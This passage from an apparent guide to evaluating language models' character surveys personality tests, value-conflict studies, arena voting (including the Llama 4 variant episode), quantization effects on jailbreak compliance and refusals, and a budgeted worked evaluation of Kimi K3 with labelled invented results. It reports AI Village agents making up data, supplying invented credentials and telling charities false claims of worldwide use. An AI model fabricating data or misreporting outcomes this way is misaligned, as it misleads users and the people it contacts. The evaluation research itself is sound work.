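Models can also recognise a personality test. Shoshannah Tekofsky works on the AI Village, a project in which about ten models run continuously with their own computers and memories. She recalls asking them to take as many personality tests as they could (*Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Thing of Things). The Claude models decided what personality they had and chose answers to match, while OpenAI's models gave neutral answers throughout to finish quickly. Only Gemini 2.5 consulted its memory of what it had done. According to *ActTraitBench* (2026), models also often agree with statements that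 contradict each other.

### Forced choices between values

A scenario test gives the model a request that it can't fulfil without favouring one value over another. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write a user request for each pair. In one request, the user needs a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Other versions of each request made the user lean towards one of the two values.

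Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers used this scale to score all twelve replies. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value in the pair divided the models more:

$$D = \max\left(\mathrm{SD}(r^{(1)}),\ \mathrm{SD}(r^{(2)})\right)$$

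where $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$ are the models' scores on the first and second value. If six models scored 5 on a value and six scored 2, its standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 divided most of the models substantially.

In the study, models from the same company tended to favour the same values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. An accuracy benchmark would not have measured these differences. All twelve models were closed, so the study offers a method for testing open-weight models but no results about them.

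The main weakness is the judge, Claude 4 Opus, which wrote the scoring scales and identified the values in each reply although it was also one of the twelve models under test. The researchers also tested whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules, this time using three AI judges. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of replies, and o3 in 36%. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's measured character may therefore depend on the judge.

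A model's priorities may also depend on how concrete the question is. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract values questionnaire with their choices in specific conflicts. For each of two values, tradition and benevolence, all ten models shifted in the same direction. Across ten values, an average of 7.8 models shifted with the majority, compared with about 6.2 if each model were equally likely to shift either way. The models seem to share a way of talking about values in general that doesn't fully carry over to particular cases.

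### Votes between anonymous answers

In a preference vote, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the votes determine each model's Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess. If model A has a score of $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is

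$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them. The prompts come from many real users, but the score combines correctness, style and everything else the voters liked, so it can't show whether a model won because it was more accurate or more charming.

In April 2025, LMArena's votes also measured a different model from the one Meta released. Meta's launch announcement for the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that many users mistook it for the public release. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference"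 and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Users who downloaded the released weights didn't get this style. According to AI News, the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality".

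Meta had labelled the version on LMArena as experimental, but readers couldn't check what that meant because the experimental weights weren't public. LMArena responded by changing its rules for developers and adding the released version to the rankings. For an open-weight model, it is more reliable for the voting site to run the published files itself or use an endpoint that someone has checked against them.

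*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Chatbot Arena's problems are systematic and may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large providers. Meta told reporters that it often tries several variants of a model. This is normal, but publishing only the highest score exaggerates that variant's quality. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

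### Letting software find the differences

The methods so far either decide in advance what to measure or, like votes, give no reason for the result. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, try to discover how two models' answers differ. Their software works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes differences, such as formal versus friendly.
2. Two other AI models judge which answer in each pair is friendlier, more formal and so on. Each judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
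3. The software drops any difference that the judges can't agree on or that barely distinguishes the models.
4. GPT-4o looks for new differences in the pairs that the software still can't tell apart.

The third step uses a separability score, which is the average of the verdicts. Each verdict is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they tie. If A's answer is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100, B's is friendlier in 20, and the rest are ties, the score is $(60 - 20)/100 = 0.4$. The software keeps anything scoring above 0.05, a very low threshold.

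In conversations from Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and used more examples and typographic emphasis. GPT-4 and Claude commented more on ethics and their own limitations. These differences identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time in both cases.

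Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on an older collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, for which 200 human annotators had already described the differences. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks strictly to the question while people wander off it. Missing the made-up facts is a serious omission for anyone describing a model's character, because a fluent invention looks the same as a fact unless the reader checks it.

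The AI judges may also share a bias. In Contreras's experiment, AI judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. On responsiveness, the models' own descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Two AI judges can agree and still miss what a human reader would notice, so a tester should have people rate at least a sample.

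*Feedback Forensics* (2025) continued this work with free software that measures named personality traits in models and in collections of human votes. The paper compares the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick in detail. If the original ranking had included such a comparison, readers could have seen what kind of answers won the votes.

### Formal tests and hands-on testing compared

| Method | What it covers | Repeatability | Resistance to gaming | Effect of the service |
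|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the model writes about itself | High if the wording stays the same | Low, because models recognise the tests | A system prompt can change the answers greatly |
| Value scenarios | Choices in short written conflicts | Good with the same judge and settings | Moderate, because new scenarios are cheap to write | Filters can add refusals |
| Preference votes | Overall appeal in users' chats | Low, because voters and prompts change | Low, because developers can tune for voters | Voters see whatever version the site serves |
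| VibeCheck | Differences in style between two models | Good with saved answers and the same judges | Moderate, if the prompts stay private | It can mistake a provider's style for the model's |
| Hands-on testing | Anything the tester notices, including long tasks | Low unless the tester saves prompts and repeats them | High for private prompts on the tester's own server | The tester may not notice it |

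Hands-on testing has the widest coverage but is the hardest to repeat. Value scenarios are probably the best formal substitute for most testers, since they test what a model does rather than how it describes itself. Someone with a list of difficult requests from their own work can run each one several times and have two people score the answers without knowing which model produced them.

A VibeCheck-style comparison can also compare an endpoint with a reference deployment of the same model. If both run the same weights with the same settings, the software should correctly identify the source of an answer only about half the time. A result of 70% would mean that the service had changed the model's style, even if its accuracy was the same.

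### What serving does to character

The best evidence that the way a model is served can change its character concerns how compression affects refusals, though nearly all of it comes from small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared compressed copies of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with the originals. In nine copies, text quality fell by no more than 2 points or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The largest drop in refusals was 68 points, in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B.

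That copy's quality score rose by 8.5 points, which suggests that the score isn't very reliable. It measured how closely answers resembled reference texts, so it can't show that the answers stayed accurate. Kadadekar did find that copies that refused less often tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. A tester can check for this warning sign by comparing the first few words of each refusal.

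*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports a more careful experiment on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it was stricter rather than better at recognising harmful requests. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%, according to an AI judge. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

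Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights produced an average effect close to zero. Reversing their signs reversed the effect, and halving them reduced Llama's drop in compliance from 10.3 points to 5.8. So the effect came from the particular pattern of rounding. A 4-bit copy made with llama.cpp changed neither Llama's nor Qwen2.5's refusals, so the number of bits doesn't reliably predict refusals either.

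Compression also changes answers about social groups. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 compressed copies of ten models with up to 14 billion parameters. On one set of conversations, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. As in other compression experiments, uncertain answers changed most, here 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. Bias also worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, differences that were not visible in the average.

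Any tiny change to the weights would probably cause some of those switches. In Kaya's experiment, even an 8-bit copy changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without changing the overall rate. A tester should therefore compare rates over many prompts rather than treat one changed refusal as a change of character.

Questionnaires suggest more stability, but this is weak evidence. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. Nine of the twelve 4-bit copies kept the original's type. However, four of the six originals had the same type, ENFJ, and the other two differed from it by one letter. Since the test barely distinguishes Llama 8B from Qwen 72B, it is unlikely to detect a subtle change within either.

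Evidence about hidden system prompts is even thinner. The closest study is by Han and colleagues, who prompted models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to side with the user hardly changed under most versions of the prompt. This suggests a system prompt can change how a model describes itself more easily than how it behaves. But a provider's hidden instructions may be longer and more specific than "be agreeable", and the experiment didn't measure tone and accuracy together.

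A provider's filters can make a model seem more cautious than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than questions on other topics, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute this to a classifier, a separate program that Anthropic ran alongside the model. A tester who saw only the refusals could have blamed the model itself. With an open-weight model, a tester can run the weights without the provider's filter and see whether the model still refuses.

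*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that one model can behave differently at different providers because of their infrastructure. The jailbreak results that Pape and colleagues got from different engines are consistent with this, as is DeepSeek R1's unreadable reasoning on Targon's endpoint. Serving can clearly change a model's refusals and manner, but for a model the size of Kimi K3, there is little evidence of how often this happens without a loss of accuracy.

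### Does character show only in long personal use?

Many experienced users believe that they have to use a model for weeks to know its character. The AI Village offers some support for this. After watching it for nine or ten months, Tekofsky describes the Claude models as steady and alike across versions. Gemini 2.5 once concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data, forgot that it had done so, and later treated the data as real.

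Short tests can confirm some habits once someone has noticed them. Tekofsky's team gave each model an empty memory and a single prompt asking it to open a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or got stuck, while o3 supplied an invented username and password. Researchers have also measured several traits that users first described informally, including flattery, wordiness, friendliness, moralising and caution. Long use may be how people discover what to test, but it is not the only way to reveal these traits.

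The claim is better supported for behaviour that builds over time. In one Village project, the models emailed charities about a tool they had made, and one charity politely declined. One model wrote in its notes that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. Other models repeated this, and after about twenty more emails they told charities that the tool was in use worldwide. The four formal methods would not detect this because they test single answers or short chats. They also don't show whether a model's manner becomes tiresome after a month, or how well it repairs a working relationship after a mistake.

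One problem with long observation is that developers keep replacing their models. Tekofsky warned that findings only four months old might no longer apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a saved copy of a model's open weights.

Memory is harder to control. Tekofsky noticed that models with months of accumulated notes sometimes did not object to things that fresh copies refused to do. An impression formed over long use therefore reflects both the weights and the notes. To tell which is responsible, the tester can repeat the most telling prompts with an empty memory.

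## A worked evaluation on a small budget

Suppose three friends, Ruth, Karel and Dan, have $2,000 to find out whether Kimi K3 reasons as well as Moonshot says and whether it is as blunt as users say. The friends, their two providers and all their results are invented, including the results for Moonshot's own API. The published scores and API prices are real, and the server rental cost is again based on an assumed rate of $6 per GPU-hour.

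### Writing down the claims

Before sending any prompts, the friends write down who made each claim and what result would count against it. Otherwise they could easily decide afterwards that whatever they found was what they had been looking for.

For reasoning, Moonshot AI reports 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 43.5% on the full version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), both without tools. Another GPQA-Diamond run would add little, because OpenRouter's K3 page, *MoonshotAI*, already lists outside scores of 93.5% and 92.9%. It lists only one for HLE, 46.9%. A faulty setting also affects HLE scores more, since low reasoning effort lowers K3's score by 22 points on HLE but 9 on GPQA-Diamond. The friends choose HLE and agree to call Moonshot's figure doubtful only if their score differs from it by more than 6 points.

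The evaluators don't expect to find a badly exaggerated score, because Epoch AI compared eight models' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs and found no significant differences. But the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of a few points, and none of the eight models came from Moonshot.

Bluntness is harder to check because there is no published figure for it. In a Hacker News thread that jeudesprits started, one user describes Kimi K2 as the only chatbot that seems to relish pointing out mistakes. *kimi k2 personal review part 1* adds that K2 had the lowest sycophancy score on a test called Spiral-Bench. Both sources are about K2, though, and the reputation may not apply to later models. In another thread, a user replying to zozbot234 remembered K2 as blunt but found "a much stronger slop vibe" in K2.5. For K3, Huxiu's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了*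 (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick called it a "neurotic" model, which isn't the same as blunt. The article connects this with K3's habit of repeatedly reworking a task.

So the friends decide to test whether K3 points out real flaws in a user's work more plainly than a closed model that all three already use. Comparing K3 with K2 would test the reputation more directly, but according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, new customers can't use the K2 series after 31 October 2026. The friends would need another provider for K2, and they leave that for later.

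### Choosing endpoints and settings

The friends send requests directly to Moonshot's API and two other providers, A and B, so no router can switch providers. Moonshot's API is the control. If it reproduces Moonshot's figure and another provider doesn't, that provider's hosting is probably at fault. If no endpoint reproduces the figure, the friends should suspect their own test first.

Provider A is one of the eleven providers whose K3 endpoints Artificial Analysis has compared with the official weights. Provider B is not among them, but Karel's employer uses it. Both charge $15 per million output tokens, the most common price on OpenRouter's page, where prices range from $9.50 to $22.50.

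The $9.50 endpoint writes about 26 tokens a second, so a 30,000-token answer takes 19 minutes. A testing program that times out after ten minutes would mark it wrong. The friends allow two hours per answer and send 20 requests at a time. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 answers of this length take about eight hours, instead of the week they would take one at a time.

Testing programs also differ in their default settings. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Moonshot used 1 for K3, so the friends set the temperature to 1 themselves. For top-p, Moonshot's launch announcement gives 1.0 for all K3 results, but its model card gives 0.95 for single-step tests such as HLE. The friends follow the card because it is more specific. They request maximum reasoning effort, send no system prompt and ask for the same output limit everywhere.

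### A short check before the main run

First, the friends use the equality test to compare each provider's output with Moonshot's. This costs less than a dollar. K3 reasons before it answers, so the short samples contain only the start of its reasoning.

They also run 20 HLE questions on each endpoint, once at maximum effort and once at low effort, to check that the effort setting works. This pilot also measures how long K3's answers are, which determines the cost of the main run. The friends leave these 20 questions out of the main run.

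In the invented results, provider A passes the equality test and provider B fails it. One of B's 20 maximum-effort answers also stops in the middle of its reasoning. A failed equality test can have a trivial cause, so the friends keep B and note both problems.

### What the benchmark costs

The pilot answers average 30,000 output tokens. For 250 questions with four repeats each, one endpoint costs

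$$250 \times 4 \times 30{,}000 = 30 \text{ million tokens}, \qquad 30 \times \$15 = \$450$$

The questions themselves are short and add only a dollar or two. Prices change often, so anyone copying this plan should check the current ones.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short check and pilot | 2.4 million tokens | $36 |
| Benchmark on three endpoints | 90 million tokens | $1,350 |
| Blind sessions | Just under 1 million tokens | $20 |
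| Rented server with eight B300 GPUs | 8 hours at $48 | $384 |
| Grading and reserve | What is left | $210 |

If the pilot answers had averaged 45,000 tokens, the benchmark alone would have cost $2,025. The friends would then have had to cut the number of repeats or use cheaper batch processing, in which the provider returns answers later. Moonshot charges 60% of its normal price for batches, or $270 for 30 million tokens. Doubleword, a provider that specialises in batches, charges $7.50 per million output tokens if the customer can wait 24 hours, or $225 for the same 30 million. A provider may configure its batch service differently from its regular one, so a tester should treat it as a separate endpoint and not mix its answers with the others.

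Testing the newer K3.1 Pro might not save money. It costs $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison, but Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) reports that it uses 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same tasks. If that held for HLE, testing each endpoint would cost $480 to $720.

### Four repeats of a question are not four questions

K3 may get one question right every time and another only half the time. Asking the same question four times gives a better estimate for that question, but no information about the questions that the friends didn't select. With $n$ questions and $k$ repeats of each, the standard error of the score is

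$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_r}{k}\right)}$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much K3's chance of success varies between questions, and $V_r$ measures how much its results vary between repeats of the same question. At a score of 44%, the two add up to $0.44 \times 0.56 \approx 0.246$. In the invented results, $V_r$ is 0.050, so $V_q$ is 0.196.

| Plan | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 questions, once each | 250 | 3.1 points |
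| 250 questions, four times each | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 250 questions, any number of repeats | Unlimited | At least 2.8 points |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Asking each question four times costs four times as much as asking it once, but hardly makes the score more precise. If the friends treated their 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate questions, they would report an error of 1.6 points when the real error is 2.9. Their 6-point threshold is about twice the real error.

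HLE has about 2,500 questions, so if the evaluators only wanted to check Moonshot's figure, they would do better to ask 1,000 different questions once each. They repeat questions because they also want to know how much one endpoint's score varies by chance, and which questions get different results on different endpoints. GPQA-Diamond has fewer than 1,000 questions, so its users have little choice but to repeat them. Epoch AI says testers usually run benchmarks like it 8 to 32 times.

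### Separating endpoints from luck

Each run in this table covers all 250 questions once.

| Invented results (% right) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 43.2 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Provider A | 41.6 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Provider B | 38.4 | 36.0 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 37.8 |

The friends first look at how much the scores vary within each row. Runs on the same endpoint have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the average of four runs has a standard error of about 0.7, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.0. Chance alone would typically produce a gap like the 1.1 points between Moonshot and provider A. Provider B is 6.2 points below Moonshot, and its best run scored lower than the worst run on either of the other two endpoints.

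This comparison is more precise than the 2.9-point error suggests because all three endpoints answered the same questions, so an unusually hard selection would lower every score. But the gap alone shows only that B does worse on these 250 questions. To judge whether it would probably appear on other questions too, the friends subtract B's result from Moonshot's for each question and calculate the standard error of the average difference. In the invented data it is 2.0 points, so the gap is about three times its standard error.

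### Three possible outcomes

Suppose provider B had scored 43%. The scores from all three endpoints would then agree with one another and with Moonshot's 43.5%, and the friends could report that K3 reasons about as well on this test as its developer says. They couldn't rule out a difference of a few points, or a fault in something HLE doesn't test, such as tool calls. HLE's questions are also public, so the friends couldn't conclude from a matching score that K3 wasn't trained on them.

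In the invented results, only endpoint B differs, and the friends read its transcripts before blaming its weights. Of its 1,000 answers, 90 stop at the same length without a conclusion, although B advertises a higher limit. Moonshot's API got 40% of those 90 questions right, so without the cutoff B might have gained about 36 right answers. That would explain 3.6 of the missing 6.2 points and leave 2.6 unexplained. Dropping the 90 answers instead would unfairly raise B's score, because hard questions need the longest reasoning and B would be excused from the ones it failed to finish.

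The third possibility is that every endpoint scores about the same, say 36%. Moonshot's own API would then be as far from Moonshot's published figure as the others, so a fault at one provider couldn't explain the gap. The friends would check whether their 250 questions were a fair sample, whether they had sent the images that go with some questions, and whether their grader had rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format.

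Even on the same benchmark, a model's score can change over time. SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's score for K3 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning about long documents, as 74.7%. OpenRouter's page now shows 88.7% from Artificial Analysis, and 79.3% even at low effort. Artificial Analysis has corrected the answers to two questions and updated the AI model that marks the test, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the test version might think Moonshot understated K3's score by 14 points.

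If the friends found no such difference, they would write that they couldn't reproduce Moonshot's figure with their settings, and ask Moonshot for its prompt and grading method. Renting a server probably wouldn't help, since they would be running the same test on it.

### Blind sessions for bluntness

Each friend contributes 20 pieces of real work with a flaw they know about, such as a spreadsheet that counts some income twice. They add 15 pieces of sound work to see whether K3 criticises everything.

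Ruth writes a script that sends each piece to K3 and to the closed model in a new session. It uses provider A for K3, because Moonshot's own service may add hidden instructions. After the first reply, the script answers both models with "I think it's fine as it is", to see whether they keep to their criticism. It then shows the friends the two conversations in random order, without the models' names or reasoning. Each friend records which model points out the flaw more plainly and, separately, which reply they would rather receive, because they might otherwise call the reply they liked better the blunter one.

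The friends also guess which conversation is K3's. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has worked. If they are right 80% of the time, they are recognizing K3 by its style, and their expectations of K3 may have affected their verdicts. They could then ask someone who has never used either model to judge. Having another model rewrite the replies in a neutral style would hide K3's identity, but might also remove the bluntness.

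Three people judging 60 pairs produce 180 verdicts, but still only 60 comparisons. The friends count the majority verdict for each pair.

After 20 pairs, K3 has been blunter in 13. If the two models were equally blunt, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{i=13}^{20} \binom{20}{i} \times \frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.26$$

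Luck alone would produce a result like this in about one test in four. After all 60 pairs, K3 has been blunter in 39. That is still 65%, but $p$ is now about 0.03, so luck is a much less convincing explanation.

The friends decided on 60 pairs before they started. If they had checked after every ten pairs and stopped as soon as $p$ fell below 0.05, the risk of a false alarm would have been well above 5%, because each check would have been another chance for one. Sixty pairs is also a fairly small sample. If K3 really were blunter in 65% of such cases, a test of this size would get $p$ below 0.05 only a little more than half the time.

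The true share could plausibly be from 53% to 77%, so the friends can say that K3 is probably blunter than the closed model on work like theirs, but not by how much. K3 criticised 4 of the 15 sound pieces and the closed model criticised 3. Those counts are far too small to show a difference.

### A day on the rented server

The friends now know what they want from the official weights, so they write and test their scripts through an API, then rent a server for eight hours. They can use the configuration that Artificial Analysis has published for its own K3 runs: eight B300 GPUs, version 0.5.16 of the SGLang engine, and a software package made for the model.

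They allow two hours to set up the server and repeat the pilot questions. If the server generates 1,000 tokens a second across all requests, they will get about 720 answers of 30,000 tokens each in the remaining six hours. A well-tuned server may be several times faster, but the friends have never set one up and don't want to depend on that speed.

The friends rerun the 40 questions on which provider B did worst compared with Moonshot, four times each. B was probably also unlucky on some of these questions, so it would do better on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. To allow for this, they spend $72 of their reserve rerunning the same questions on B.

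| 40 surprising questions (invented results) | First attempt | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 65% | Not rerun |
| Provider B | 20% | 33% |
| Official weights on the rented server | – | 58% |

The 45-point gap between Moonshot and B was partly bad luck, but a 25-point gap remains between B and the official weights, so the likely cause is B's endpoint rather than K3. The friends also run 40 randomly chosen questions on their server, and it scores close to Moonshot. If they had tested only the surprising questions, they couldn't have told whether their server was set up well in general.

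Finally, they send the 60 flawed pieces of work to the server, which takes a few minutes, and compare its replies blind with provider A's. The friends judge the server's replies blunter about as often as provider A's, so provider A probably didn't make K3 seem blunter than it is.

### What the published report must state

In the friends' evaluation, K3 scored 44.0% (± 5.7 points) on 250 HLE questions through Moonshot's API, consistent with Moonshot's 43.5%. It scored about the same through provider A and 6.2 points lower through provider B, partly because B cut off long answers. It was blunter than the closed model in 39 of 60 blind comparisons. Readers can check these results only if the friends also publish how they ran K3.

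Researchers often don't report the software they used to run a model. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used an AI model to find 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight text models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 36% named the inference engine. Another 6,098 linked to code on GitHub, but 460 of those links led to deleted or empty projects, and 1,778 to projects that didn't list the software they needed.

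By Pape and colleagues' counts, about 54% of the papers either listed the required software or, where there was no usable code, named the engine. Their conclusion that authors rarely report the software that ran the model is therefore a little strong. But a list of required software may leave out version numbers, and it doesn't usually give the temperature or the prompt template.

They recommend that authors report different details depending on how they reached the model. Someone who runs the weights can describe the whole configuration. A customer of a hosted service can't, but can give the date, the exact model name, every request setting and any version code the service returns. Anyone who uses a router should also record which provider handled each request, and whether the router retried failed requests or sent them elsewhere. The table applies this to the friends' report and adds a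 few details.

| Detail | For a hosted endpoint | For the rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model name as sent, and any version code returned | Repository and exact revision of the files |
| Provider and date | Company, endpoint and time of each run | Cloud company, GPU type and date |
| Engine | "Not disclosed", unless the provider names it | Name, version and launch settings |
| Precision | The provider's label, marked as its own claim | 4-bit experts, 16 bits for the rest |
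| Prompt template | "Applied by the provider" | A copy of the template file |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | The same |
| Reasoning | The exact effort value sent, and whether earlier reasoning went back with follow-up questions | The same |
| Limits | Output limit requested and the longest answer received, context window, timeout, retries | The same, as set in the engine |
| System prompt | None sent, plus the input token count for a one-word message | None |
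| Transcripts | Every prompt, reasoning text and answer, with its score | The same |

Evaluators can easily forget to record a model's revision. Artificial Analysis records one for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but gives only the repository name for K3. A developer can replace the files in a repository without changing its name, so the name alone may not identify the weights.

Scores for each question let other people repeat the paired comparison between endpoints, which they can't do from averages. Transcripts let them look for cut-off answers and grading mistakes that the friends missed. But future models may train on HLE questions if the friends post them openly, so the friends publish the question numbers and scores openly and put the benchmark transcripts in a password-protected archive. They also remove names and private details from their own work before releasing the blind sessions.
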